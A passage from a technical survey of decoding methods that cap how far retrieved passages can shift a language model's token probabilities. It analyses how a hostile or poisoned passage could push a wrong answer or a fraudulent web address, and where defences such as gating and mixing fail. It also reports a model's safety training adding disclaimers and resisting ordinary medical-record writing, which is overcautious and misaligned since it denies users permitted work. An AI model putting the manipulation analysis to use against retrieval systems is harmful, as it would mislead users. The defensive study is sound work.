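If the odds of any group of tokens can change by at most a factor of e^r, the group's probability can change by at most (e^(r/2) − 1)/(e^(r/2) + 1). The largest change occurs when the probabilities before and after are equally far from one half, on opposite sides. When one of eight passages is replaced and C = 1, r is 0.5, so the total variation distance is at most 0.124, close to RobustRAG's limit of 0.125.

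The two caps differ greatly for rare tokens. Suppose the first word-piece of a fraudulent web address has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If a system samples from the average of eight probability distributions, one hostile passage can raise this to about 1 in 8 by putting all its probability on that token. Under DClip with C = 1, replacing an honest passage with a hostile one can raise it by at most a factor of e^0.5, to 1.65 in 100,000.

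### What all the passages together can change

Averaging also limits the passages' combined effect, because the average of adjustments clipped to between −C and C stays in that range. No logit ends up more than C away from its no-retrieval value, and no gap between two logits changes by more than 2C, regardless of the passages' number or content. In the mountain example, Everest leads by 2 without retrieval, which is exactly 2C. Seven hostile passages would leave it 0.375 ahead, and eight could at most produce a tie, whereas RobustRAG's vote failed with four.

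The extra protection comes from φ₀, not from the honest passages. Suppose the model has no preference between the two mountains without retrieval, every honest passage uses its full budget to favor Everest, and every hostile one uses it to favor Fuji. The gap is then 2C(n − 2h)/n, which is positive only if honest passages are in the majority, whatever the value of C. C sets how much the passages count against the model's own knowledge, and it limits honest passages as much as hostile ones, even when that knowledge is wrong.

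### Other norms, and rescaling instead of clipping

Some systems measure the size of a passage's list of logit adjustments by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Some shrink the whole list by a single factor to fit the budget C, instead of capping each entry separately. For example, if C is 1 and an honest passage adjusts Everest by +4 and Fuji by −2, shrinking the list to a Euclidean norm of 1 changes these adjustments to about +0.89 and −0.45.

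| Rule | Everest | Fuji | Added to Everest's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip each entry | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Rescale until the largest entry is 1 | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rescale until the Euclidean norm is 1 | +0.89 | −0.45 | 1.34 |
| The same, if 100,000 other tokens also shift by 0.1 | +0.13 | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Clipping leaves small adjustments unchanged but can make different large ones equal. With a limit of 1, a passage that adjusts Everest by +4 and K2 by +2 ends up adjusting both by +1. Rescaling keeps the proportions, but one extreme entry shrinks all the others in that passage's adjustment. An attacker gains nothing from this, because other passages' adjustments are unaffected.

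Rescaling by the largest entry gives the same 2C/n guarantee as clipping. For the same C, a Euclidean budget gives a tighter guarantee, since two entries whose squares add up to at most C² can't differ by more than √2 × C. However, tiny changes to tokens that nobody would choose use up most of that budget. In the last row of the table, C would have to be about 32 to leave the passage's adjustment unchanged, and one of eight passages could then change a gap by up to 5.6. Clipping leaves the same adjustment unchanged with a C of only 4, which limits the change to 1.

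*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) limits the Euclidean norm of the logits themselves. It puts all the retrieved documents into one prompt, rescales the resulting logits to a norm of at most C, and adds random noise. Two logit vectors with norms of at most C are at most 2C apart, so changing the documents can't move the rescaled logits by more than 2C. This limit applies to the whole prompt, so changing a single document can shift them by the full 2C.

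### Truncation can break the cap

Sampling from the full vocabulary often produces poor text, because the many unlikely tokens together have a noticeable probability. A common remedy is top-k sampling, which keeps the k tokens with the highest logits and gives all others a probability of zero.

If the system picks the k tokens after adding the passages' adjustments, the limit on odds no longer holds. Suppose k is 2 and the final logits are 2.6 for Everest, 0.10 for Fuji and 0.05 for K2. Fuji is in the top two and has a probability of 7.6%. Removing one passage lowers Fuji's logit by 0.125, so K2 takes its place and Fuji's probability drops to zero. No logit moved by more than C/n, but the ratio of Fuji's probabilities with and without the passage is infinite. This breaks privacy, because a single occurrence of "Fuji" would prove that the passage was in the prompt.

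Taking the top k tokens of φ₀ instead solves the problem, since no passage affects φ₀ at a given step. But it excludes any token that the model considers unlikely without the passages, and the passages may have been retrieved to supply such tokens. Vinod and colleagues therefore extend the list slightly. Their method, Top-k+, keeps every token whose logit in φ₀ is at least ℓ − 2C/n, where ℓ is the k-th highest logit in φ₀.

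The formula subtracts C/n twice because one passage can both lower the threshold and raise a token towards it. If the passage lowers the logits of the top k tokens, they still stay at or above ℓ − C/n, so the new k-th highest logit can't be lower than that. The passage can raise any other token's logit by at most C/n, so a token it lifts into the top k must have started at ℓ − 2C/n or higher. The extended list includes all such tokens but depends only on φ₀.

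The extension is small in practice. With seven reference texts and k = 100, the list averaged 101 to 113 tokens, depending on C, and the model drew only one to four tokens from the extension in each generated text of up to 500 tokens.

Top-k+ lowers the threshold enough to account for the lift from only one passage. With C = 1 and eight passages, it lowers the threshold by 0.25, so a name that starts 1 below the threshold stays off the list even if all eight passages raise its logit by the full 1. Including every token that the passages could jointly lift into the top k would require lowering the threshold by 2C, which would lengthen the list. This exclusion matters more for question answering than for InvisibleInk's task, since a name newer than the model's training data could start well below the threshold.

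### A privacy method applied to manipulation

Vinod, Amin, Wang and their colleagues all built their systems for privacy, to stop someone who reads the output from working out what a confidential document contains or whether the system used it at all. Resisting manipulation requires the same bound. If adding a document barely changes the output distribution, the output reveals little about the document, and the document's author has little control over the output. The limits on logits, gaps and odds hold for any text, including a hostile passage.

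Other parts of these systems serve only privacy. This kind of privacy guarantee requires random sampling, because a greedy choice can flip with certainty when two tokens are nearly tied, revealing something about the documents. A system that only needs stable answers can use greedy decoding wherever the margin is large enough. Privacy loss also accumulates over every token generated, so C must be small for a long text with a strict privacy target. Someone defending against false passages could instead choose C according to how much they trust the model's own knowledge.

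Vinod and colleagues tested how closely generated texts resembled real ones. All their references were genuine records, so the results show how much useful information gets through the cap, but not how well the cap withstands an attack.

### InvisibleInk's results

The main task was to write fictional hospital discharge notes that resemble real ones. The model, usually TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), received a different set of real notes for each text. Vinod and colleagues scored the results with MAUVE, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a collection of generated texts matches a collection of real ones. The privacy parameter ε covers a whole text, and a higher ε means weaker privacy and a larger C. Each token requires one more model run than there are notes.

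| Privacy parameter ε | InvisibleInk, 8 runs | InvisibleInk, 32 runs | Amin and colleagues, 64 runs | Amin and colleagues, 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9 | 69.2 | no text | no text |
| 3 | 69.0 | 70.9 | no text | 55.2 |
| 5 | 70.3 | 73.5 | no text | 69.5 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 70.1 |

"No text" in the table means that the method used up its privacy budget before generating anything. At ε = 10, InvisibleInk did better with 8 runs per token than the method of Amin and colleagues did with 128. The comparison favoured the older method, because Vinod and colleagues calculated its privacy loss as if one note had half its real influence. InvisibleInk saved less time than the difference in runs suggests. It took about 4 hours to generate a thousand texts with 16 runs per token, while the older method took about 12 hours with 128.

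The gain over using no notes is modest. TinyLlama scored 68.6 without any. The version with 8 runs scored lower than that at ε = 1 and 3.4 points higher at ε = 10. The small values of C probably explain much of this. In a related test with seven notes, C was 0.08 at ε = 1 and 0.66 at ε = 10. At that test's temperature of 1.2, a C of 0.66 means that all seven notes together could change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of three.

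The larger Llama 3 8B scored lower, with 62.9 at k = 100 for both ε = 1 and ε = 10. Vinod and colleagues attribute the low scores to its safety training, which makes it less likely to write medical records and more likely to add disclaimers.

At a temperature of 1.1 and ε = 10, TinyLlama scored 72 with Top-k+ truncation and 65 with the full vocabulary. The full-vocabulary score rose to 70.4 at a temperature of 1.0, so truncation helped less than the first comparison suggests. Llama 3.2 1B, which has a vocabulary four times as large, gained more from truncation, scoring 76 with it and 62 without it at the same temperature.

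A second test used synthetic Yelp reviews to train a classifier that sorted real reviews into 50 classes. The classifier reached 33.0% accuracy when trained on reviews from InvisibleInk at 8 runs per token, and 29.4% when trained on reviews from the older method at 128 runs. Vinod and colleagues caution that poor text can score well on such tests, because a few keywords are often enough to identify the class.

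### Adding adjustments instead of averaging them

Averaging the passages' logit adjustments shrinks each passage's share of the influence as the number of passages, n, grows, while the limit on their combined effect stays the same. Summing the adjustments instead keeps each passage's limit fixed, so many passages that agree can outweigh any initial preference.

*Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a few labelled examples of a task, one per run, and adds the log-probabilities from the runs. The method is meant to produce answers that reveal nothing about any single example. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so without a cap, one run that gave the right answer a probability near zero would rule it out. To prevent this, the method puts a floor of −γ on each log-probability. The paper's printed definition of clipping sets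 values below the floor to zero, which would give the least likely tokens the best possible score, but its later description sets them to −γ.

One of their tests measured how much accuracy is lost to isolation and clipping before any randomness is added for privacy. A model had to learn invented names for pictures, so it couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and guessing among the five options would give 20%. With four examples in a single prompt, it answered 89.0% correctly. Accuracy was 82.6% with one example per run and clipped log-probabilities, and 76.0% when each run counted as one vote for its top answer. With 20 examples, the two ways of combining separate runs were nearly equal, at 83.3% and 82.6%, but the single prompt still reached 89.8%. Keeping the full set of probabilities therefore helps most when there are few runs to combine, as is usual with retrieved passages.

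With randomness added for privacy at ε = 4, the difference between clipped log-probabilities and single votes was larger. On a news classification task with eight examples, clipped log-probabilities scored 86.3% and single votes 65.5%. The model scored 65.4% with no examples.

*RAG with Differential Privacy* (Grislain, 2024) applies a similar sum to retrieved documents. It runs the model once per document and converts the probabilities into scores relative to that run's top token, using a parameter α. When α is near 0, a token's score is close to the log of the ratio between its probability and the top token's. At α = 1, the score is that ratio minus 1. A very large α comes close to a single vote for the top token.

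The method then centres each document's scores, so that the highest and lowest are equally far from zero, and rescales them if the largest exceeds C. It sums the scores from all documents and adds θ times the log-probabilities from a run with only public text. The system draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(εU/2C), where U is the token's total. One document can change a token's total by at most C, so removing it changes the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter for a single token.

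At α = 1 the result resembles RobustRAG's vote. A document that gives Everest a probability of 0.9 and Fuji 0.05 puts Everest's score 0.94 ahead, and a hostile document can put Fuji's score 1 ahead. Grislain's method clips scores rather than differences from φ₀, so an irrelevant document adds the model's own guess to the total. Under DClip it would add almost nothing. Raising θ keeps the answer closer to the one from public text but doesn't cap the documents' combined effect, which grows with their number.

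Grislain also changed the retrieval step so that adding one document doesn't push out another. The method keeps every document above a randomly drawn similarity threshold, rather than the k most similar documents. One document can shift the threshold's distribution only slightly. Using a similar approach with DClip could keep honest passages from being displaced, although the number of passages would vary.

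To test the method, Grislain generated about 5,000 documents about patients with invented diseases, such as "Flumplenaxism", which could not have been in any model's training data. At ε of about 5, accuracy became reasonable only when at least 100 documents contained similar information. Question answering typically retrieves five or ten passages, and often only one or two contain the answer.

### Huber's censored ratio test

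Clipping evidence is older than language models. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) applies it to deciding between two hypotheses from a series of observations. The classical test divides each observation's probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, then multiplies these ratios. A single ratio near zero or infinity can decide the outcome, whatever the other observations are. Huber kept every ratio between two fixed numbers, c′ and c″, so that a small minority of observations can't override the majority.

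The logarithm of Huber's product is a sum of clipped log-ratios, which has the same form as the sum in DClip. The ratios also correspond if the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule. A passage then raises the log-odds of Everest over Fuji by the log of the ratio between the passage's probability if Everest is the answer and its probability if Fuji is. Each passage thus corresponds to one observation, and a hostile passage to an observation with an extreme ratio.

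Huber proved that the censored test, which clips the log-likelihood ratios, is the most robust in the worst case when the true distribution may differ somewhat from the assumed one. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) extends the approach to broader hypotheses and to tests whose error rate holds whenever the statistician stops collecting data. In privacy research, *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (2018) proves that the same clipping, with added randomness, gives a private test that needs the fewest observations possible, up to a constant factor. According to *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026), however, a clipped test always needs more data than the best non-private test to reach the same accuracy.

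Huber's optimality proof doesn't extend to retrieved passages. His test multiplies the ratios because it treats the observations as independent, but several web pages may copy the same source. His limits c′ and c″ also follow from an assumption about how far the true distribution can differ from the ideal one. InvisibleInk derives C from a privacy target, the length of the text and the number of references, none of which depends on how many passages are likely to be false.

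## Fixed mixing weights: what they cap and what they leave open

A simpler way to limit a passage's influence is to give it a fixed share of the output. The system runs the model once without passages and once with the passage, then combines the two distributions using a weight w between 0 and 1. The guarantee depends on whether the system mixes probabilities or logits.

### Mixing probabilities

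Linear mixing gives each token x the probability

p(x) = (1 − w) p₀(x) + w pᵢ(x)

The mixture's probability for x differs from the no-retrieval probability p₀(x) by w(pᵢ(x) − p₀(x)), so its total variation distance from p₀ is w times the distance between pᵢ and p₀. That distance is at most 1, so the passage shifts the output distribution by at most w. With w = 1/8, the probability of any set of next tokens changes by at most 12.5 percentage points.

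The formula also keeps every token's probability at or above (1 − w) p₀(x), since w pᵢ(x) can't be negative. In the mountain example, Everest starts at 88.1%, and a hostile passage with a weight of 1/8 can't push it below 77.1%.

However, linear mixing doesn't limit how many times more likely a token can become. With a weight of 1/8, a hostile passage can raise the probability of the start of a fraudulent web address to about 1 in 8, however unlikely it was without retrieval, as with the plain average of eight distributions in the previous section. If that probability was one in a million, it increases 125,000-fold, whereas the clipped-logit cap with C = 1 and n = 8 allows an increase by a factor of at most 1.28.

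A system can split a total weight W equally among n retrieved passages. Replacing one passage then shifts the output distribution by at most W/n, and replacing all of them shifts it by at most W. At W = 1 the no-retrieval distribution gets no weight, and the output is the plain average of the per-passage distributions that underlies RobustRAG's vote.

### Mixing logits

Multiplicative mixing applies the same weights to logits, giving φ = (1 − w) φ₀ + w φᵢ. After softmax, each token's probability is proportional to p₀(x)^(1−w) × pᵢ(x)^w.

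Statisticians who combine forecasts call the two methods linear and logarithmic pooling. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), logarithmic pooling averages the forecasters' log-odds, is more sensitive to their low probabilities, and typically performs better on real data. That sensitivity helps if the forecasters are honest, but a hostile passage can rule out a token by giving it a probability of zero, as in an unclipped sum of log-probabilities. This can happen at any positive w.

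A fixed weight alone therefore doesn't cap the shift, and an attacker can exploit this without an exact zero probability. With w = 1/8, Everest's lead of 2 logits shrinks to 1.75, and an eighth of the passage's own lead for Fuji is subtracted from that. Fuji wins if the passage alone puts it more than 14 logits ahead. The hostile passage in the previous section put it 22 ahead, with a logit of 12 for Fuji and −10 for Everest.

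The table compares three rules on that passage and on another that puts the rare token 22 logits ahead of both mountains. For the clipped rule, the other seven passages are empty.

| Rule | Fuji (11.9% without retrieval) | Rare token (1 in a million without retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing, w = 1/8 | 22.9% | 1 in 8 |
| Multiplicative mixing, w = 1/8 | 73.1% | 1 in 12,000 |
| Clipped adjustments, C = 1, n = 8 | 14.8% | 1.28 in a million |

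Multiplicative mixing kept the rare token's probability low because the model had scored it almost 14 logits below Everest, and mixing kept seven eighths of that gap. A passage that favored the rare token strongly enough would still overcome it.

### The influence coefficient in RePCS

*RePCS* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) models ordinary RAG as linear mixing. It assumes that the output with passages is (1 − η) times the no-retrieval distribution plus η times Q, the distribution the model would produce from the passages alone. Nothing in the system enforces η, which the paper calls the retrieval-influence coefficient, or keeps it small.

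The theorem states that if the mixing weight η is at most ½, the KL divergence between the outputs with and without passages is at most η²/(2(1 − η)), which is 0.0056 for η = 0.1. If the theorem were true, a small weight would limit KL divergence as well as total variation.

The proof assumes that the chi-squared divergence between Q and the no-retrieval distribution p₀ is at most 1/(1 − η)². This divergence is the average of (Q/p₀ − 1)² under p₀, and it has no upper limit, because it grows as Q puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under p₀. If Q puts all its probability on a one-in-a-million token and η is 0.1, the KL divergence of the mixture from p₀ is 1.06, about 190 times the supposed maximum. The bound also fails for ordinary tokens. If Q puts all its probability on Fuji, the KL divergence is 0.031, more than five times the maximum. The KL divergence of the mixture is at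 most η times that of Q from p₀, which also has no upper limit.

Le and colleagues justify the linear form by arguing that the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes logits, blend in proportion to η. But blending hidden states would roughly blend the logits, which is multiplicative mixing, not linear.

RePCS is a detector that flags an answer as coming from the model's memory when the KL divergence falls below a threshold, which it sets using 500 questions the model can't answer from memory. The faulty theorem therefore doesn't undermine the test results. On 10,000 questions about wireless networks, the score was lower for a memorised question than for one that needed retrieval in 91.8% of comparisons. The test included no hostile passages.

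### When a mixture changes the model's token

*From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) derives exact conditions for a mixture to override a model's choice. The mixture combines the predictions of an unchanged language model with those of a memory, a neural network that learns from retrieved text in advance and then predicts tokens without a search. The derivation also applies when a passage, rather than the memory, supplies the second distribution.

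Suppose the model prefers token y to token v by a in probability, while the memory prefers v to y by b. A linear mixture switches to v exactly when

w b > (1 − w) a

If the memory is certain of v, then b is 1 and the mixture switches to v whenever the lead a is below w/(1 − w), which is about 0.143 for w = 1/8. The general rule from the background section compares the lead with twice the total variation limit, so it would guarantee that the choice stays the same only for leads above 0.25.

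At w = ½, the threshold reaches 1, the largest lead possible. Above ½, a memory that puts all its probability on one token therefore overrides the model, however confident the model was. In the mountain example, Everest leads by 0.762 and remains the top answer despite any hostile passage as long as w is below 0.43.

With multiplicative mixing, the condition has the same form but compares log-odds. If m is the model's lead for y in logits and r is the memory's lead for v, the mixture switches when w r > (1 − w) m. Han and colleagues emphasise that only a correspondingly confident memory can then override a confident model. But r has no maximum, so a switch is possible at any positive weight. They train their memory on lists of the 64 most likely tokens, with all other probabilities set to zero. They note that if the memory fitted those lists perfectly, any token missing from both the list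 and the training text would have zero probability at any positive weight.

Both forms were tested with Mistral 7B on 38,627 questions, each with a weight of 0.3 chosen on separate questions. An existing memory that uses linear mixing corrected 633 of the model's wrong answers and made 482 right ones wrong. The newly proposed memory, which adds to the logits, corrected 704 and made 381 wrong.

The two memories had also learned from different targets. When Han and colleagues trained both kinds on the same targets, the additive one preserved 96.1% of the model's correct answers and corrected 1.5% of its errors, while linear mixing preserved 94.1% and corrected 2.3%. The memories learned from Wikipedia, and nobody planted false text in it, so the results show how often imperfect memories override a correct answer but not what an attacker could do.

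### kNN-LM

kNN-LM (2020) is a well-known system with a fixed linear weight. It stores a large collection of text as pairs, each with a vector representing a stretch of text and the token that came next. At each generation step, it finds the k stored vectors closest to the current text, gives closer ones more weight, and adds up the weights for each token that followed. It then mixes the resulting distribution with the model's own.

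The original system used a weight of 0.25 on the WikiText-103 dataset, according to Han and colleagues. The retrieved entries together could therefore shift the output by at most 0.25 in total variation, and couldn't change a greedy choice that led by more than 1/3 in probability. But the cap applies only to the entries' combined weight. The individual weights come from a softmax over distances, so one entry much closer than the rest can receive almost the full 0.25, even if the system retrieves hundreds.

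The worst case for linear mixing is a neighbour distribution that is certain of one token, and this method usually comes close to it. In Han and colleagues' collection of 74.6 million positions, the neighbour distribution had at least 95% of its probability on a single token 87% of the time, compared with 22% for the language model's distribution. A higher temperature spreads the probability, but it also gives distant, less relevant neighbours almost as much weight as the nearest.

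Later papers have used kNN-LM, with stores of genuine text, as a baseline for accuracy. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, tested four models on three question sets and found that kNN-LM changed a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by at most 1.5 points in either direction.

### Context-aware decoding

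Some methods deliberately give the retrieved text a weight above 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding to make models follow the supplied text more closely. It runs the model with the text and without it, then computes

φ = φc + α(φc − φ₀)

where φc are the logits with the text and α is positive. This equals φ₀ + (1 + α)(φc − φ₀), so the method multiplies the text's adjustment by 1 + α. Shi and colleagues report a 14.3% gain in factuality for summaries by LLaMA, an early model from Meta, and found the method particularly effective when the text contradicts what the model has learned. A hostile passage benefits in the same way. In the example where a passage raises Fuji's logit from 0 to 4, ordinary RAG gives Fuji 88.1%, and α = 0.5 increases that to 98.2%.

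Amplification can even produce a token that ranks first neither with nor without the passage. Suppose Everest's logit is 2 in both cases, and the passage raises Fuji's from 0 to 1.5. Everest ranks first both times, but at α = 0.5 Fuji's logit becomes 2.25, while Everest's stays at 2.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example with a similar outcome. Asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model answered Michael Gambon both without a text and with a text that named him. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. So did AdaCAD and CoCoA, two later versions that adjust α at each token based on signals such as how much the two distributions differ.

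Tao and Agrawal propose a gate that chooses which logits to use at each token. It uses the no-retrieval logits if the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the retrieved text is at most 0.3 and the top token without the text leads by at least 0.3 in probability. Otherwise it uses the logits with the text, or context-aware decoding if the distribution with the text has no clear top token. Under greedy decoding, the text has no effect on the current token when the gate selects the no-retrieval logits.

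But the retrieved text helps determine whether the gate selects the logits computed with it. In the example where Everest and Fuji trade places, the divergence is 0.33, which exceeds the threshold, so the system uses the logits computed with the hostile passage and answers Fuji. The gate blocks small shifts and lets large ones through in full, so it doesn't bound influence by any of the measures.

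The tests included deliberately misleading texts, such as a passage about 1978 for a question whose answer is 1 January 1979. On questions that the model had answered correctly and confidently, or that the text could help it answer, adding the gate to the three contrastive methods raised average accuracy by 7 to 42 points. Tao and Agrawal chose the thresholds on the same test sets, using Llama 3.1 8B.

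In a separate test of 100 questions with misleading texts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 50% correctly without the text and 29% with it. The gate raised accuracy with the text only to 31%. On questions of this kind, it used the no-retrieval logits for about 74% of tokens, but one wrong token can make the whole answer wrong.

### Retrieval-Augmented Decoding

Retrieval-Augmented Decoding, by Nguyen and colleagues, adds stored logits to the model's own. The method starts from a few questions with verified answers. At every position in each answer, it stores an embedding of the last eight tokens and the model's logits for the next one. Ten examples produce 313 entries. During generation, it finds all entries whose embeddings are similar enough to that of the last eight tokens, averages their logits with weights that depend on similarity, and adds α times the average to the model's logits, with α typically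 0.3 to 0.5.

The paper describes the added term as bounded and concludes that it changes the chosen token only when the model is uncertain. But the only bound is α times the largest logit in the store, and stored logits aren't clipped. If only one entry is similar enough, it receives all the weight. If that entry gave Everest −10 and Fuji 12, then at α = 0.5 Everest would fall from 2 to −3 and Fuji would rise from 0 to 6. The method also doesn't subtract φ₀ from the stored logits, so even an entry identical to the model's current logits shifts the output. In this example, it would raise Everest's lead from 2 to 3.

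The evidence for the claim comes from a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the steps of Qwen2.5 7B's answers by the model's uncertainty. Their method changed almost no tokens in the more certain half of the steps, and 37% in the most uncertain quarter. All the stored answers were true, however, so the result applies to typical entries, not hostile ones.

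The method raised the combined score by 0.9 to 5.0 points across the four models and three question sets. Setting α to 1 lowered performance, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to relying too heavily on the retrieved logits. They didn't test stores with false or highly varied entries.

### Grounded Decoding

Grounded Decoding, from Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, mixes logits with a weight that changes from token to token. One run of the model reads the question and all the documents, as in ordinary RAG. The other reads the documents without the question. The weight on the second run is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the product of three numbers:

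- a constant that sets the maximum
- a trust score between 0 and 1, which rises with the retriever's relevance scores
- a conflict score between 0 and 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs divided by ln 2

The constant limits the weight, but both runs include every document, so neither can serve as a reference that an attacker can't reach. At a weight of zero, the method is ordinary RAG, which has no cap. The adaptive part may make matters worse, because a passage written to rank highly in search also raises the trust score, and the weight is greatest on the facts an attacker would want to change. In one biography, the weight on the documents-only run was 0.06 for "The", 0.66 for the year "1947" and 0.64 for the place name "Trieste".

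With Llama 3 8B, Grounded Decoding raised the share of supported facts in biographies from 71.2% to 84.5%. Linear mixing of the same two runs reached 82.5%, and Shihab and colleagues consider it a reasonable substitute. Replacing the documents-only run with one that read only the question lowered the share to 76.5%. All these tests used a fixed copy of Wikipedia with no planted documents. Shihab and colleagues warn that relying more on retrieved text makes the system more sensitive to poisoned collections.

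### A limit on downward changes only

*RADD* (Niu and Li, 2026) uses a mixing weight to correct a ranking. The task is to fill gaps in a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as which state a county belongs to. A retriever scores every possible answer, and a second model re-examines a shortlist using text and images. Here the retriever provides the reference, and the weight limits the second model's influence.

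Let π be the retriever's distribution over the shortlist, q the second model's distribution, and c the estimated probability that the shortlist contains the right answer. For each candidate on the shortlist, the system adds this correction to the retriever's score:

ln[(1 − c) + c q/π]

The expression in brackets is a linear mixture divided by π, so the floor for linear mixing applies here too. The correction is at least ln(1 − c), so at c = 0.5 no candidate's score falls by more than 0.69. Increases have no such limit. At the same c, a candidate with π = 0.001 and q close to 1 gains about 6.2. Niu and Li acknowledge that the bound doesn't protect a correct top answer, because another candidate's score can rise above it. The floor disappears as c approaches 1.

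On DB15K, which has 19,804 test queries, the corrections turned 921 wrong top answers into right ones and 534 right ones into wrong ones. Mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when correct answers appear nearer the top, rose from 41.16% with the retriever alone to 42.80% with the full method. With c fixed at 1, it was 41.24%, so most of the gain depended on moderating the second model. Niu and Li did not test text generation or false evidence planted by an attacker.

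## Staying within a set distance of a trusted model

A system can limit how far a retrieved passage moves the output from a reference distribution. For each token, it measures the distance between the two distributions and lowers the weight on the passage's logits until that distance is within a set limit. A fixed weight wouldn't guarantee this, because the shift also depends on how extreme the logits are. The reference distribution comes from a model that hasn't read the retrieved text. This model is the trust anchor, the part of the system that the defence assumes an attacker can't influence. Other defences use particular sources as the trust anchor, such as signed or highly ranked ones.

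The idea comes from research on copyright, where the aim is to stop a model from reproducing protected text that it memorised in training.

### Near access-freeness

To win a US copyright case, an author must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts are substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a mathematical definition on these two conditions. They call a model p k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

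Δ(p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x)) ≤ k

Here safe_C is a model trained without access to C, and Δ is a divergence between two distributions over complete outputs, either KL divergence or the largest log-ratio. The largest log-ratio limits how much more likely an output can be than under the safe model, but doesn't directly limit how much less likely it can be. Budgets below are in nats (natural-log units). Vyas and colleagues use bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

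Retraining a model once for every protected work would take far too much compute. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* describes a method that splits the training data in two and trains a model on each half. If each work appears in only one half, one of the two models has never seen it. For every possible output, the method takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The combined model is k-near access-free with k at most −log₂(1 − TV) bits, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models.

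This k is measured rather than capped, and it grows without limit as the two models disagree more. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose the training procedure also stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas. Given that description, the model that saw the work outputs it with certainty, so it gives every other text a probability of zero. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is then zero for everything but the copy, and after rescaling the copy has a probability of 1. The combined model still satisfies the definition, but with a k so large that it rules nothing out.

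The budget therefore has to be fixed in advance. Vyas and colleagues' second algorithm does this by drawing a complete output and rejecting it if its log-ratio exceeds a threshold. It starts again after each rejection, though, and Cohen notes that in a case like the lookup table it may never finish.

### How Anchored Decoding chooses each token

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, enforce a budget during generation. They use a safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and a stronger "risky" model that may have memorised protected works. The ideal output distribution would be as close as possible to the risky model's while staying within a total KL budget K of the safe model's. Finding it would mean searching over every possible text, so the method solves a smaller version of the problem at each token:

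1. Before generating anything, compute the prefix debt. For each token of the prompt, take the log of the ratio between the risky and the safe model's probability for it, and replace negative values with zero. The debt is the average of the five largest values.
2. Divide K by the maximum number of tokens T to get a base rate k. The allowance for token number t is tk, minus the KL divergence already spent on earlier tokens, minus the prefix debt. If the result is negative, the allowance is zero.
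3. Run both models on the prompt and the answer so far to get the next-token distributions p_s (safe) and p_r (risky).
4. If the KL divergence of p_r from p_s fits within the allowance, use p_r unchanged. If the allowance is zero, use p_s.
5. Otherwise, use a distribution p proportional to p_s^(1−w) × p_r^w, with w set so that its KL divergence from p_s equals the allowance.
6. Draw a token, record the divergence spent, and return to step 2.

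The formula in step 5 is the multiplicative mixing of the previous section. It follows from minimising KL(p ‖ p_r) + λ KL(p ‖ p_s), where λ is the price of moving away from the safe model. Setting the derivative for each token to zero gives

ln p = (ln p_r + λ ln p_s)/(1 + λ) + constant

so w is 1/(1 + λ). The divergence from p_s rises steadily with w, which reduces the problem to a search for one number. He and colleagues use Newton's method, with bisection as a backup, and stop after at most 20 iterations.

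The prefix debt makes the method stricter from the start if the prompt looks like the opening of a memorised book. In the tests, copying clustered at the beginning of the output, and with a large debt the safe model alone generates the first few tokens.

Carrying unused allowance forward saves it for the few tokens that account for most of the difference between the two models, which mostly agree on common words. At a base rate of 0.1 per token, a text that uses none of its allowance on the first five tokens can use 0.6 on the sixth. In He and colleagues' comparison, this gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than giving every token the same allowance or letting the risky model run freely until it had used the total allowance.

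The guarantee extends to the whole text through the chain rule for KL divergence, by which the divergence between two distributions over texts equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences. Step 2 keeps the running sum at or below tk for every possible text, so the expected sum after T tokens is at most K.

### What a budget allows for one bad event

An operator can't tell directly from a budget in nats how likely a particular bad output can become. Suppose the anchor gives some event, such as naming the wrong mountain, a probability of a = 1%, and the budget k is 1.

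If the budget limits the largest log-ratio, no output can be more than e times as likely as under the anchor. Summing over the outputs in the bad event shows that its probability is at most e^k × a, or 2.7%.

A KL budget allows much more. Let q be the event's probability under the constrained output. Reducing a distribution to a yes-or-no question can't increase KL divergence, a rule known as the data-processing inequality, which *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies to whether a model solves a maths problem. Therefore

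q ln(q/a) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)) ≤ k

With a = 0.01 and k = 1, the two sides are equal at q = 0.357, where the terms on the left are 1.28 and −0.28. The event's probability can therefore rise from 1% to about 36%. An output distribution can reach this limit by raising the event's probability to 35.7% and scaling down the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor.

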